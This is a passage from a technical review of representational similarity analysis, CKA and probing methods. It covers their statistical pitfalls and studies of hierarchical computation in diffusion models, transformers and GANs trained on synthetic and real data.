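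so the hidden activations can change from h to Qh without any effect on the output. If Q stretches some directions more than others, RSA and CKA change all the same. The hidden layer can also carry information about the input that the output weights ignore. This leaves so much freedom that Braun and colleagues could arrange a network's hidden activations in the shape of an elephant while it still solved its task.

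The freedom largely disappears if the network must also minimise either the total size of its weights or the size of its hidden activations plus its output weights. Braun and colleagues analyse both conditions. Under either one, the training data fully determine the similarities between inputs.

Networks were then allowed to drift at random among solutions that compute exactly the same function. RSA scores involving unconstrained networks fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function, while scores between constrained networks stayed constant. But two constrained networks with the same function did not match perfectly if they minimised different quantities.

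When the researchers linearly predicted one network's hidden activations from another's, R² depended mainly on which kind of solution each network had, though it was slightly higher on average for networks with the same function. Unconstrained networks predicted others well even when the functions differed, because they had kept information that their own task didn't need. Constrained networks predicted unconstrained ones worst. A layer that predicts brain activity or another model's features well may therefore do so because it kept more of its input.

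Whether these results matter for image generators depends on which kind of solution ordinary training finds. In the linear networks, neither good performance on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs requires a constrained geometry. Robustness to small random errors in the weights does. With suitably scaled errors, the expected loss is

(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + c) / 2P

where X holds the P training inputs as columns and c doesn't depend on the solution. The loss is therefore lowest when the hidden activations and output weights are small.

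Nonlinear networks have similar freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. Ordinary training from small initial weights grouped the digits by class. They then reshaped the hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. A simpler way to change the geometry is to add hidden units with outgoing weights of zero. These units can dominate the distances between the images' hidden activations without affecting the output.

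No ordinary training run would produce elephants, so this shows what similarity scores can't rule out but is much weaker evidence that they usually fail. Shi and colleagues prove a related result for linear autoencoders. Without a penalty on large weights, random differences in the starting weights keep two runs' CKA below 1 however much data they train on. The penalty makes the geometry independent of the starting weights. However, their experiments on more realistic networks contradicted several of the theory's predictions. For generators, the practical test would be to train several small copies from different starting weights and check whether a concept's depth profile stays the same.

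*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proposes removing the task-irrelevant part of a representation before computing RSA, because that part can dominate the raw score and make networks with the same function look arbitrarily different. After this step, RSA has a simple positive relationship with ridge regression. This step is harder to apply to a generator, where almost any detail of the activations may affect some detail of the picture. The paper also cites correlations of 0.64 to 0.73 between raw ridge regression, RSA and CKA scores across a collection of models, so in practice the methods agree fairly often.

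### Tests across many measures

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison, and covers 24 similarity measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. In each of its six tests, there is a reason to expect some representations to be more alike than others. In one test, the researchers added artificial shortcuts to the training data that gave away the correct label, and varied how reliable these shortcuts were. Networks trained with equally reliable shortcuts should resemble each other more than networks trained with shortcuts of different reliability.

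The table shows selected results for ResNet18, an image classifier, on 100 ImageNet categories. The Jaccard measure is the size of the overlap between two sets of nearest neighbours, divided by the size of their union. In every row, 1 is the best possible result.

| Can the measure detect… | PWCCA | SVCCA | CKA | RSA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| training on randomised labels? | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
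| reliance on different shortcuts? | 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| different amounts of image augmentation? | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| how far apart two layers are? | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| how much two networks' predictions differ? | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

RSA recovers the order of the layers almost perfectly but is a poor indicator of whether two networks make the same predictions. CKA does well in every row except the last, but its good results don't carry over to other networks. Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity was the best overall for vision, while RSA and SVCCA didn't stand out in general.

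These results support using a nearest-neighbour measure alongside CKA or RSA. They are less informative about concepts because the benchmark compares classifiers with each other, mostly at the last hidden layer, and includes no image generators or labelled reference structures.

In *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated a problem closer to that of deciding which of two concepts explains a layer better. They generated artificial responses from 20 features, then tested how often each method selected the true features over a rival set in which some had been replaced. When the response was a weighted sum of features, regression selected correctly more often than RSA with correlation distance and Spearman correlation, but not more often than RSA with Pearson correlation. When the response was an S-shaped function of a coordinate derived from the distances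 between stimuli, RSA with correlation distance did better than regression, but RSA with Euclidean distance did not.

Gao and colleagues also point out that RSA can still be good at telling models apart when its correlations are low. For example, if distance from the viewer scores 0.06 and lighting scores 0.03, the difference may be reliable even though both scores are small. To check this, researchers can resample the images and count how often the order of the two concepts reverses.

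### Chance scores with few images or many channels

CKA can be high for completely unrelated data. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for two tables of independent random numbers with n images and p and q columns. It can be written as

CKA ≈ √(p / (p + n + 1)) · √(q / (q + n + 1))

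Both factors approach 1 as the number of columns grows. Suppose a researcher compares Stable Diffusion's pooled layers with an unrelated reference of 768 columns, using 1,854 images. If all channels were independent and equally variable, the expected CKA would be 0.21 at the outermost stages, which have 320 channels, and 0.35 at the bottleneck, which has 1,280. CKA, like R², would therefore peak at the bottleneck even though the reference is unrelated. The unpooled bottleneck has 81,920 columns, and two unrelated layers of that size would have an expected score of 0.98.

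Real channels are correlated, so the number of columns overstates the problem. Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the average CKA over all ways of shuffling the images:

E[CKA] = √(PR_X · PR_Y) / (n − 1), where PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The λᵢ are the variances of a table's principal components. The participation ratio (PR) is 1 when all the variance lies along one direction and m when it is spread equally over m directions. The blocks of a diffusion transformer all have the same width, but their participation ratios can differ, so their chance scores can differ too.

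Murphy and colleagues used brain recordings to demonstrate the problem. They compared two image classifiers with recordings of people viewing photographs of objects, 720 for functional MRI and 1,854 for MEG, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. CKA between the classifiers and the recordings rose from layer to layer even after the researchers shuffled the recordings so that each photograph was paired with the response to a different one. For functional MRI, the correct pairing scored only slightly higher than the shuffled one, and for MEG the two scored the same.

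The bias comes largely from the diagonals of the two similarity matrices, which hold each image's similarity with itself. These entries are always positive, and in wide layers they are large, but they contain no information about how images relate to each other. Debiased CKA sets them to zero and corrects the centring accordingly. Let K and L be the two similarity matrices with zero diagonals, ΣK the sum of all entries of K, and tr the sum of a matrix's diagonal. Then

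H(K, L) = [tr(KL) + ΣK · ΣL / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · Σ(KL) / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

debiased CKA = H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L))

The average debiased CKA score over all shufflings is exactly zero, and individual scores can be negative. Using it, Murphy and colleagues found a small positive similarity for functional MRI and none for MEG, random data or shuffled data. The correction removes only the chance component, so debiased CKA still gives little weight to concepts with little variance.

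Recording too few channels has the opposite effect. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) shows that CCA and CKA underestimate similarity when computed from a small sample of a system's units, because the sample's main directions no longer line up with those of the full system. This mostly affects brain recordings, since every channel of a generator is available. But it also applies to random projections, which researchers might use to shrink an unpooled activation.

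### Controlling for low-level similarity

Two images of beaches tend to have similar colours, layouts and distances from the viewer, so a layer that only preserves colours will get a positive RSA score for distance. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) corrects for this by measuring how similar the inputs are, using regression to remove that similarity from each layer's similarity matrix, and comparing what remains.

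With a single control matrix, this amounts to a partial correlation. Write r_LC for the correlation between the layer's dissimilarities and the concept's, and r_LP and r_CP for their correlations with the dissimilarities between the inputs. Then

partial r = (r_LC − r_LP · r_CP) / √((1 − r_LP²)(1 − r_CP²))

Suppose a layer correlates at 0.30 with distance from the viewer and at 0.60 with input similarity, and that distance and input similarity correlate at 0.40. The partial correlation between the layer and distance, controlling for input similarity, is (0.30 − 0.24)/0.73, or about 0.08. Most of the original score came from similarity already present in the input.

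For a diffusion model, the natural control is the noisy latent that the network received. Researchers can add more control matrices, such as one for object category when they test for distance. The adjustment removes only the similarity that these matrices capture. If the layer preserves coarse layout and the control measures pixel colour, similarity in layout will remain and may still look like evidence that the layer encodes distance. The adjustment can also remove too much. Hue is a low-level property, so removing pixel similarity would remove much of what a test for hue is meant to detect. A set of images in which the concepts vary independently avoids both problems.

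### Why 124,750 pairs are not 124,750 observations

*Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision* (Fang, 2026) studied a world model, a network that learns to predict what happens next in an environment. An agent moved at random through an empty grid, and the network compressed each view into 32 numbers. Fang used RSA to test whether these numbers reflected the agent's position and the direction it faced.

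The test used 500 states, which form 124,750 pairs. The RSA score for direction stayed between 0.035 and 0.074 during training, and Fang reports p < 10⁻³⁰ for the lowest value. That p-value is roughly what one would get by treating every pair as an independent observation, although each state appears in 499 pairs.

In a simplified case, the layer and the concept each consist of one number per state. Linear CKA is then the squared correlation between the two numbers, so a score of 0.035 means a correlation of 0.19 across 500 states. If the states are independent, the p-value is about 0.00003, which is still significant but more than 25 orders of magnitude larger than 10⁻³⁰. The states were probably not independent, though. An 8×8 grid surrounded by walls has 36 open cells and four directions to face, so many of the 500 states must have been repeats.

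The shuffling test of Gröger and colleagues avoids this error, because it shuffles whole images (here, whole states) instead of pairs. After K shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1)

With 200 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. The test assumes that if there were no relationship, any two images could be swapped. Groups of related images break this assumption. The study by Braunstein and colleagues used 50 generated pictures for each noun, so if the reference describes nouns, researchers would have to shuffle the nouns and keep each noun's pictures together.

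Even a valid p-value only shows that the score is unlikely to be zero. In Fang's test, an encoder with random weights scored 0.029. The lowest score for direction, 0.035, came at the end of training, so by then training had added almost nothing to this measure. However, Fang also uses 0.029 as the baseline for position, so it is unclear whether that score is for direction or position. Fang warns against reading the small direction scores as large effects and relies mainly on position, which scored 0.144 on average across three training runs. That is better evidence, but neighbouring cells often give similar views, so it would be useful to repeat the test while controlling for view similarity.

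Among the published checkpoints, probe accuracy for direction was lowest (51%) after 5,000 steps, when the RSA score was highest. After 100,000 steps, accuracy had risen to 65% and the RSA score had fallen to its lowest value. Guessing would give 25%, and the probe reached 55% on the random encoder, so three quarters of its advantage over guessing at 100,000 steps did not depend on training the encoder. Direction seems to have become somewhat easier for the probe to read while accounting for less of the overall geometry.

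### What similarity scores add to probes

Comparing geometry is still useful despite these problems. In the network of Lampinen and colleagues, a linear probe decodes both features perfectly, even though one accounts for ten times as much variance as the other. RSA and CKA are sensitive to this difference, which probe accuracy can't show.

Prominence can matter in practice. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on a network's activations to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one. A new tool built on a generator's activations with limited data might likewise rely on the most prominent concepts. The features also differed in how large a push it took to change an answer, which may affect how well each withstands disturbances.

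A high CKA score for a single concept also guarantees that the concept is linearly readable, at least on the same images. The earlier formulas for CKA and R² add up the same squared correlations, but CKA multiplies each one by λᵢ/√(Σ λⱼ²), which is never greater than 1. Therefore

CKA ≤ R²

A CKA of 0.8, for example, implies an R² of at least 0.8. This guarantee is most useful when both scores are well above their values on shuffled images.

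The main objection to relying on geometry is that it directs attention to whatever is easiest to see, which Lampinen and colleagues compare to searching only under a streetlight. Their extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. A system that worked this way could use a concept at every step without representational similarity analysis or a linear probe detecting it. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and similar constraints may push trained networks towards more readable formats.

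### What a low or a high score supports

A low similarity score suggests only that the concept explains little of how far apart the layer places these images, as measured by the chosen distance. It isn't evidence that the concept is absent or unused. If a probe predicts the concept accurately on new images and clearly outperforms the same probe on the network's input and on an untrained copy of the network, the layer most likely encodes the concept in directions with little variance.

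A high similarity score supports the claim that the concept, or something that varies with it, organises the layer's activations. For this, the score must be well above those for shuffled images and an untrained network, and the obvious alternatives must not vary with the concept across the test images. Even then, the score doesn't show that the network uses the concept, because the units responsible for the score could have no effect on the output.

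Chen and colleagues showed that linear probes can decode distance from the viewer from Stable Diffusion's layers, and that editing the representation of distance changes the picture. A low RSA score for distance in the same layers would suggest that distance is a minor part of their geometry, but it would not weaken the evidence that the model uses it.

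## Generators trained on data whose structure is known

When researchers write the rules that generate the training data, they know every hidden variable of every example. Their labels contain no errors, and they don't have to guess which concepts a generator might represent, as they do with photographs. They can change one variable and keep the rest, and they can make the variables independent of each other. For some kinds of artificial data, they can also work out the best possible denoising algorithm, which nobody knows for photographs, and compare a trained network with it.

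### The Random Hierarchy Model

Much of this work uses the Random Hierarchy Model, a method for generating artificial data that Cagnetta and colleagues introduced to study classifiers. Each example is a tree in which a class at the top expands into parts, and those parts into smaller parts. The network receives only the bottom row. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, compare this structure to a picture of a snow leopard, where the animal has a head and paws, and the head has ears, eyes and a mouth.

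A production rule specifies a group of lower-level symbols that can replace a higher-level symbol. The model has four settings: the number of levels L, the number of symbols in a group s, the number of different symbols at each level v, and the number of rules per symbol m. Here is a small grammar with L = 3, s = 2, v = 3 and m = 2:

| Symbols | Production rules |
|---|---|
| Level 3 (classes) | A → DE or FD; B → DD or EF; C → EE or FF |
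| Level 2 | D → PQ or RR; E → QP or PR; F → QQ or RP |
| Level 1 | P → xy or zz; Q → yx or xz; R → yy or zx |

To generate an example of class A, we pick one of its rules at random, say A → DE. We then pick rules for D and E, say D → PQ and E → PR, and finally a rule for each of the four level-1 symbols. One possible result is this string of eight visible symbols, with spaces added to show the pairs:

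xy xz zz yy

Groups that can replace the same symbol are synonyms. For example, xy and zz both stand for P, so exchanging them changes visible symbols but nothing above them. PQ and RR are synonyms one level higher because both stand for D. Exchanging them can change four visible symbols, but D and the class stay the same.

No group can stand for two different symbols, so a complete string determines its whole tree. Generating a string takes seven choices between two rules, which gives 2⁷ = 128 strings per class. The grammar therefore allows 384 of the 6,561 possible strings. In the actual model the rules are random, so the hidden symbols have no names or meanings that a person would recognise.

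### Belief propagation

Suppose noise has erased the second symbol, leaving x? xz zz yy. The first pair must be xy or xz, so the rules for that pair alone make y and z equally likely. Belief propagation finds the right answer by sending probabilities up the tree and then back down.

In the upward sweep, the first pair is P or Q with probability 1/2 each, while the other pairs are certainly Q, P and R. One level higher, the left half is either PQ, which stands for D, or QQ, which stands for F. The right half is PR, which stands for E. At the top, class A produces DE and no class produces FE, so the class must be A.

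The downward sweep uses this to fill the gap. If the class is A and the right half is E, the left half must be D. If the second pair is Q, D must have produced PQ, so the first pair is P and the missing symbol is y. The information needed to choose y over z came from the right half of the string and passed through the class.

With noise instead of a gap, the sweep starts from the probability of each visible symbol given its noisy value. Let ψ(c, a, b) be 1 if c → ab is a rule and 0 otherwise. For the left symbol a of a pair, with neighbour b and parent c, the two sweeps are

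up(c) ∝ Σ ψ(c, a, b) · up(a) · up(b), summed over a and b

down(a) ∝ Σ ψ(c, a, b) · down(c) · up(b), summed over b and c

The probability of each symbol is proportional to up × down. The downward sweep uses up(b), so the algorithm must store the results of the upward sweep at every level.

A diffusion model that predicts clean data should output the average of all clean examples, weighted by how likely each one is given the noisy input. If the data have a tree structure with known rules, belief propagation computes this average exactly, so researchers know what a perfect network would output.

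A U-Net's contracting half could carry out the upward sweep and its expanding half the downward sweep, with the skip connections passing along the upward results that the downward sweep needs. *U-Nets as Belief Propagation* (Mei, 2025) proves that a U-Net can approximate the algorithm on certain tree-structured data. The paper's upper bound on the number of training examples needed for accurate denoising grows as a power of the string's length d, not exponentially. In a simple case with two possible symbols, the bound grows roughly as d⁸/ε⁶, where ε is the allowed error.

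The theorem assumes that the symbols in a group are independent once the symbol above them is known, so it doesn't cover the Random Hierarchy Model. Class A in the small grammar produces DE or FD. If the two positions were independent, A would also produce DD, which belongs to B, and FE, which belongs to no class. Mei also uses layers that differ from standard convolutions and assumes that training finds the best weights. The result therefore shows that the U-Net layout suits belief propagation, but not that trained U-Nets perform it. Mei suggests checking this in pre-trained networks such as Stable Diffusion.

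### Sensitivity to synonyms in each layer

In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) looked inside U-Nets trained on the Random Hierarchy Model. The noise replaces visible symbols at random, and the network predicts the clean string. The encoder has one block for each level of the grammar, and each block merges s neighbouring positions. The decoder mirrors the encoder.

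If a layer represents the hidden symbol P, its activations should be almost the same for xy and zz. To measure this, the researchers took a string x and made a variant x̃ by choosing the rules at one level afresh. For xy xz zz yy, a fresh choice at the lowest level might give zz yx zz zx. They then compared the change in activations a with the difference between two unrelated strings x and y:

S = E‖a(x) − a(x̃)‖² / E‖a(x) − a(y)‖²

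S is 0 if exchanging synonyms doesn't change the layer's activations, and 1 if it changes them as much as switching to an unrelated string does.

As the number of training strings grew, the network lost its sensitivity to synonyms one level at a time, starting at the bottom of the grammar. Deeper encoder layers became insensitive to synonyms at higher levels. In the decoder, sensitivity returned layer by layer towards the output, which has to specify individual visible symbols. The network began to generate strings that obeyed the rules at a given level when it became insensitive to synonyms one level below. Because these changes coincided, the change in activations is less likely to have been incidental.

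Favero and colleagues explain the effect of training data by how easily a network can detect synonyms. Synonyms such as xy and zz occur in the same contexts, so they have the same correlations with symbols elsewhere in the string. These correlations weaken with each level. For level ℓ, their typical size is about 1/√(v³mˡ⁺²), writing l for ℓ in the exponent, while P training strings give sampling noise of about 1/√(v²mP). The correlations become detectable when the two are equal, which gives

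P ≈ v · mˡ⁺¹

With eight rules per symbol, each further level therefore takes about eight times as many examples. The lowest level is an exception and needs only about vm examples, because the network can memorise the valid groups. In experiments with two-level grammars, the number of examples needed grew with m as predicted.

#### How strong the evidence for ordered computation is

The architecture imposes part of the order. With s = 2, a position in the first encoder block depends on two visible symbols, in the second block on four, and in the third on eight, so the first two blocks could not identify a class that depends on all eight. But the architecture doesn't force any block to treat synonyms alike. The U-Nets did so only when trained on enough data, so this part of the result is learned.

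Like an RSA score, S gives little weight to directions with little variance. If the earlier example layer (3a, b) encoded the hidden symbol instead of colour and the choice of synonym instead of shape, S would be only 0.1. The encoder may therefore keep details that barely affect S.

The skip connections make the decoder results harder to interpret. Each decoder layer receives the output of an encoder layer that is still sensitive to low-level synonyms, so the decoder layer could be sensitive too without having expanded a hidden symbol into its parts. Researchers could learn more by replacing the encoder's activations for P with those for Q and blocking the skip connections that carry the original pair. If the decoder uses the hidden symbol, it should then produce yx or xz.

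Any other algorithm that groups synonyms would also be insensitive to them, so this insensitivity isn't specific evidence for belief propagation. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) ran a closer test on transformers that either identified the class of a string or filled in masked symbols. Their data came from a similar grammar, but they could remove the correlations created by its upper levels. They trained transformers on one version of the data and tested them on another.

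The transformers were as accurate as a belief propagation algorithm that made the same, now incorrect, assumptions about the data. Their probabilities were also close to the algorithm's, even on unfamiliar inputs. Agreement on inputs where the algorithm is no longer optimal is strong evidence that the networks compute nearly the same function, because being good at the task wouldn't be enough to produce that agreement.

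Attention patterns and probes suggested that successive layers combined symbols over increasing distances, as the upward sweep does. This is better evidence for a learned order than the U-Net result, because attention can connect any two positions from the first layer. However, the network had as many layers as the grammar had levels, which may have encouraged it to handle one level per layer. Filling in masked symbols resembles a single denoising step, but these transformers weren't image generators.

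### Which levels change at which noise level

Another way to look for a hierarchy is to add noise to an example, denoise it and see what has changed. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart first did this for the Random Hierarchy Model, using belief propagation instead of a trained network. Their grammar had ten levels, 32 symbols per level and eight rules per symbol, with each rule replacing a symbol with a pair of symbols from the level below. As noise increased, low-level symbols changed gradually, while the class stayed the same up to a threshold and then suddenly became no more predictable than chance.

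An approximate formula for the upward sweep explains the threshold. If p is the average probability assigned to the correct symbol at one level, the probability one level higher is

p′ = [p² + fc(1 − p²)] / [p² + f(1 − p²)]

The term f = 1/4 is the share of possible pairs that the rules use, and c = 7/255 is the chance that a wrong but valid pair is a synonym of the right one. If p starts at 0.35, it rises to about 0.97 after ten levels, but if it starts at 0.25, it falls to 0.03, which is chance. A small difference in noise at the bottom level can therefore determine whether the class is preserved.

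Below the threshold, the rules correct errors because most wrong combinations are invalid. This correction works in deep trees only if s·f is less than 1. In the small grammar above, s·f is 4/3, so with many more levels even slight noise would make the class unrecoverable.

For photographs, Sclocchi and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet without class labels. They compared each original photograph with its denoised version by passing both through ConvNeXt, a separate image classifier. Similarity in the classifier's early layers fell smoothly as noise increased, while similarity in its final output dropped sharply about halfway through the noise schedule. Beyond that point, similarity was higher in the early layers than in the final output. In one example, a dog became a jaguar but kept its paws and ears.

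The layers in this experiment belong to ConvNeXt, not to the generator, so the result is evidence about which features survive a given amount of noise but doesn't locate those features within the U-Net. It also concerns the order across denoising steps, where the class is mostly settled once the noise falls below the threshold, while details continue to change. Within a single pass, belief propagation follows a different order, from low-level symbols up to the class and back down to the symbols.

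The follow-up study *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues, 2024) gives further evidence that photographs have a hierarchical structure. It divided pictures into a 7×7 grid and used CLIP to measure how much each patch changed. Patches changed together in blocks, which were largest near the noise level where the class changed. The Random Hierarchy Model predicts this peak, because a change in a high-level symbol alters many visible symbols at once. In artificial data with long-range correlations but no hierarchy, the blocks kept growing with noise, so spatial correlation alone doesn't explain the peak in photographs.

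### The order of learning and the order of computing

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, studied when a diffusion model learns each concept during training. They describe pictures as points in a concept space, which has one axis for each independent property, such as colour or size. If G is the process that turns a list of concept values z into a picture, the concept signal of property i is

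σᵢ = |∂G(z)/∂zᵢ|

A concept's signal measures how much the picture changes when that concept changes. In one experiment, researchers trained models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then requested small blue ones. Models learned colour faster when the red and blue were more different, and size faster when the two sizes were further apart. If one concept had a much stronger signal, a model at first got that concept right and the other wrong.

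Ordinary prompts didn't always reveal what a model had learned. With these prompts, some runs reliably produced small blue circles after about 8,000 training steps, but others didn't. From about 6,000 steps, all five runs succeeded if the researchers exaggerated the colour in the prompt or added a "blue" component to its internal representation. In a test on photographs of celebrities, a model didn't learn to produce women with hats from ordinary prompts within two million steps, but it did produce them when the researchers changed its internal representations. Judging a model only by its response to ordinary prompts can therefore make it seem to learn a concept later than it did.

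Park and colleagues used classifiers to judge the generated pictures. They did not measure the depth in the network at which colour and size appeared, so their results do not show the order in which a finished network computes concepts. A stronger contrast between red and blue can make a network learn colour before size during training, but the finished network might still compute both in the same layer.

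In the Random Hierarchy Model, there is a reason for the two orders to match. Recognising D requires its parts, and grouping the synonyms of those parts makes D easier to learn. Colour and size in the circle pictures don't depend on each other in this way. Even independent properties may not be learned separately. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?*, Liang and Fiete (2024) trained diffusion models to draw a blurred spot at a given horizontal and vertical position. The internal representations began without structure, then formed a disordered two-dimensional surface, and finally an ordered one. The models learned the two coordinates in a coupled way even when the training data covered one more evenly than the other.

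Favero and colleagues also tracked a U-Net as it trained on ImageNet. They compared its images with real photographs using the features of ResNet-18, another classifier. The statistics of early-layer features matched first, then those of deeper layers. The generator thus learned textures and other local features before the overall composition, as the theory predicts, but this result too concerns only the order of learning during training.

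### What carries over to photographs

Diffusion models trained on photographs show the same general pattern. They learn local features before global ones, and adding noise changes the class abruptly but low-level features gradually. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that the core findings also hold for flow matching, a newer training method related to diffusion. The specific match between layers and levels is much less certain to hold for photographs, because it comes from networks whose shape follows a known tree.

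Photographs don't have such a tree, because objects overlap, vary in number and can appear anywhere in the picture, whereas each part in the Random Hierarchy Model has a fixed position. A text prompt can also supply the class before the network has processed any of the image, while the U-Nets of Favero and colleagues had to infer it from the noisy string. Each stage of a U-Net encoder combines information from a wider area than the last, which constrains the order in which it can detect features. A diffusion transformer doesn't have this constraint, because its first block can already combine information from the whole picture.

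The model's levels also differ from many of the concepts people want to find. A low-level feature in this theory may be an eye or a nose, not necessarily an edge or a colour. Distance from the viewer and lighting aren't parts of an object, so a hierarchy of parts gives no reason to expect one before the other. Testing whether generators trained on photographs process such concepts in a consistent order requires depth profiles of those generators.

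Computer-rendered scenes could partly close the gap. Researchers could vary geometry, materials and lighting independently, train a small generator on the rendered images, and measure S at every layer while changing one property at a time. For example, relighting a scene without moving anything would show which layers represent its geometry independently of the lighting. Editing those layers during generation would then test whether the network uses that representation to draw shadows.

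## Whether depth follows a human-interpretable order

In the many depth profiles researchers have plotted for generators trained on photographs, object parts and categories usually become easier to read over the first blocks, then harder towards the output. The popular explanation is that the network works from coarse properties to fine ones, and the peak is where the level of detail suits the test. An experiment that Meng and colleagues published in October 2026 supports a different explanation, that the semantic information is a by-product of predicting the training target.

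### What an ordering claim has to show

The claim that a generator determines a scene's layout first, then its objects, then its colours would require the three depth profiles to have distinct peaks, further apart than the shifts caused by choosing different test images. In Stable Diffusion, most of the concepts that Linhardt and colleagues tested peak at the same block, so few of them can be ordered by depth.

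The order should also hold for individual images, for different starting noise and for separately trained copies of the network. Suppose colour peaks at block 5 and category at block 15 in 60% of images, and the other way round in the rest. The average peak is then at block 9 for colour and block 11 for category, so colour seems to come first even though category comes first in 40% of the images.

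If training produces the order, a copy of the model with random weights shouldn't show it. If the copy does show it, the order comes from the architecture or from how hard each concept is to decode.

Finally, later stages have to depend on earlier ones, as in the example of distance and lighting. Otherwise, two peaks at different depths may belong to two computations that run side by side.

Research on language models shows that an ordering claim can easily fail these tests. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) reported that the layers of the language model BERT process grammar before meaning, as traditional language software does. This order held on average, but in individual sentences BERT sometimes determined higher-level relations first and used them to determine a part of speech. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar order in two other versions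 of BERT, but the useful information for each task was spread over several layers.

One way to summarise such a profile is its centre of gravity,

centre = Σ n(k) · k

where n(k) is the share of the total weight that falls on layer k. *Probing via Prompting* compared these centres in GPT-2. An ordinary probe reproduced BERT's order, but another method placed three supposedly later tasks before parts of speech. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the original claim and concluded that it lacks conclusive empirical support. Their own probe also takes account of word position, training rounds and random seeds.

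### Why depth cannot add information

In a network where each layer receives only the previous layer's output, no layer can contain information that the previous one lacked. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, explain this with the data processing inequality. For a concept c and the activations hₖ after layer k,

I(c; hₖ₊₁) ≤ I(c; hₖ)

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. A probe's score can still rise with depth, because it measures how easily a linear model can read the concept. In the network that Lampinen and colleagues trained, for example, a linear probe for the hard feature does no better than chance on the input but is always right on the last hidden layer.

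The same thing happens in larger networks. When Alain and Bengio probed the image classifier ResNet-50 for ImageNet categories, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last of 16 residual blocks, with an almost unbroken decline in between. Training isn't always necessary for such a decline. In a small network for handwritten digits, layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

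The statement that a concept "emerges at block 12" can only mean that a probe begins to detect it there. If probe accuracy falls in later blocks, those blocks may have discarded the concept or kept it in a form that the probe detects poorly.

Text-to-image generators receive more than the previous layer's output. If a prompt p also enters at each block, the inequality becomes

I(c; hₖ₊₁) ≤ I(c; hₖ, p)

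and the image tokens can gain information about a category at block 12 by copying it from the prompt. An empty prompt rules this out, but it also removes part of what the network normally does.

Skip connections also complicate the order, because they can let a signal bypass layers. In an extreme case, Alain and Bengio trained a 128-layer network with a connection that bypassed the first half. The network learned its task, but probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed half.

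A milder version of this affects Stable Diffusion. Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections*, generated two pictures from the same starting noise and replaced parts of one U-Net pass with the corresponding parts of the other. Replacing the bottleneck had almost no visible effect, but replacing two skip connections at the 16×16 stage transferred the spatial structure. For example, a zebra took on the silhouette of an elephant but kept its own stripes and colours.

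In a U-Net, a concept can therefore be most readable at the bottleneck and still have little influence on the picture. It can also become more readable in the expanding half because a skip connection brings it back, without any computation in the layers between. A profile drawn as a single line from the first layer to the last connects layers that don't form a single path.

### Layout, objects and colour in a GAN

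The early evidence for a human-like order came from GANs. In *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019) compared the generator to an artist who sets up a room's perspective, adds the furniture and then refines the lighting and decoration. They trained a StyleGAN on images of bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms, then tested which layers controlled each of these properties.

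They generated 500,000 images and scored each with ready-made classifiers for properties such as indoor lighting. For each property, they took the 2,000 highest-scoring and 2,000 lowest-scoring images and trained a linear classifier to separate the vectors that had produced them. The unit vector n at right angles to the classifier's boundary gives a direction in which the property should increase. To check that it does, they shifted 1,000 new vectors z and measured

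Δs = average of max(F(G(z + 2n)) − F(G(z)), 0)

where G is the generator and F the property's score. Since StyleGAN feeds the vector into every layer separately, they could apply the shift to a few layers at a time. They also showed edited pictures to 20 people, who chose the most appropriate layers for changing each property. The grid sizes below follow from StyleGAN's design, which has two layers at each size.

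| Layers | Grid size | Property these layers control | People who chose these layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 4×4 | Layout | 95% |
| 3–6 | 8×8 and 16×16 | Objects | 90% |
| 7–12 | 32×32 to 128×128 | Attributes, such as lighting | 85% |
| 13–14 | 256×256 | Colour scheme | 75% |

At the first two layers, a shift changed only the layout, even when its direction came from the lighting or colour classifier. Shifting "indoor lighting" at all layers also changed the furniture, but shifting it only at layers 7 to 12 did not.

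In a generator of bedrooms, the linear classifiers reached at least 72.3% accuracy for every attribute, including "railroad". A boundary can therefore separate images by their classifier scores for an attribute that the generator doesn't control. Mistaking this separation for control is a common error in probing, and measuring the effect of a shift also filtered out such cases.

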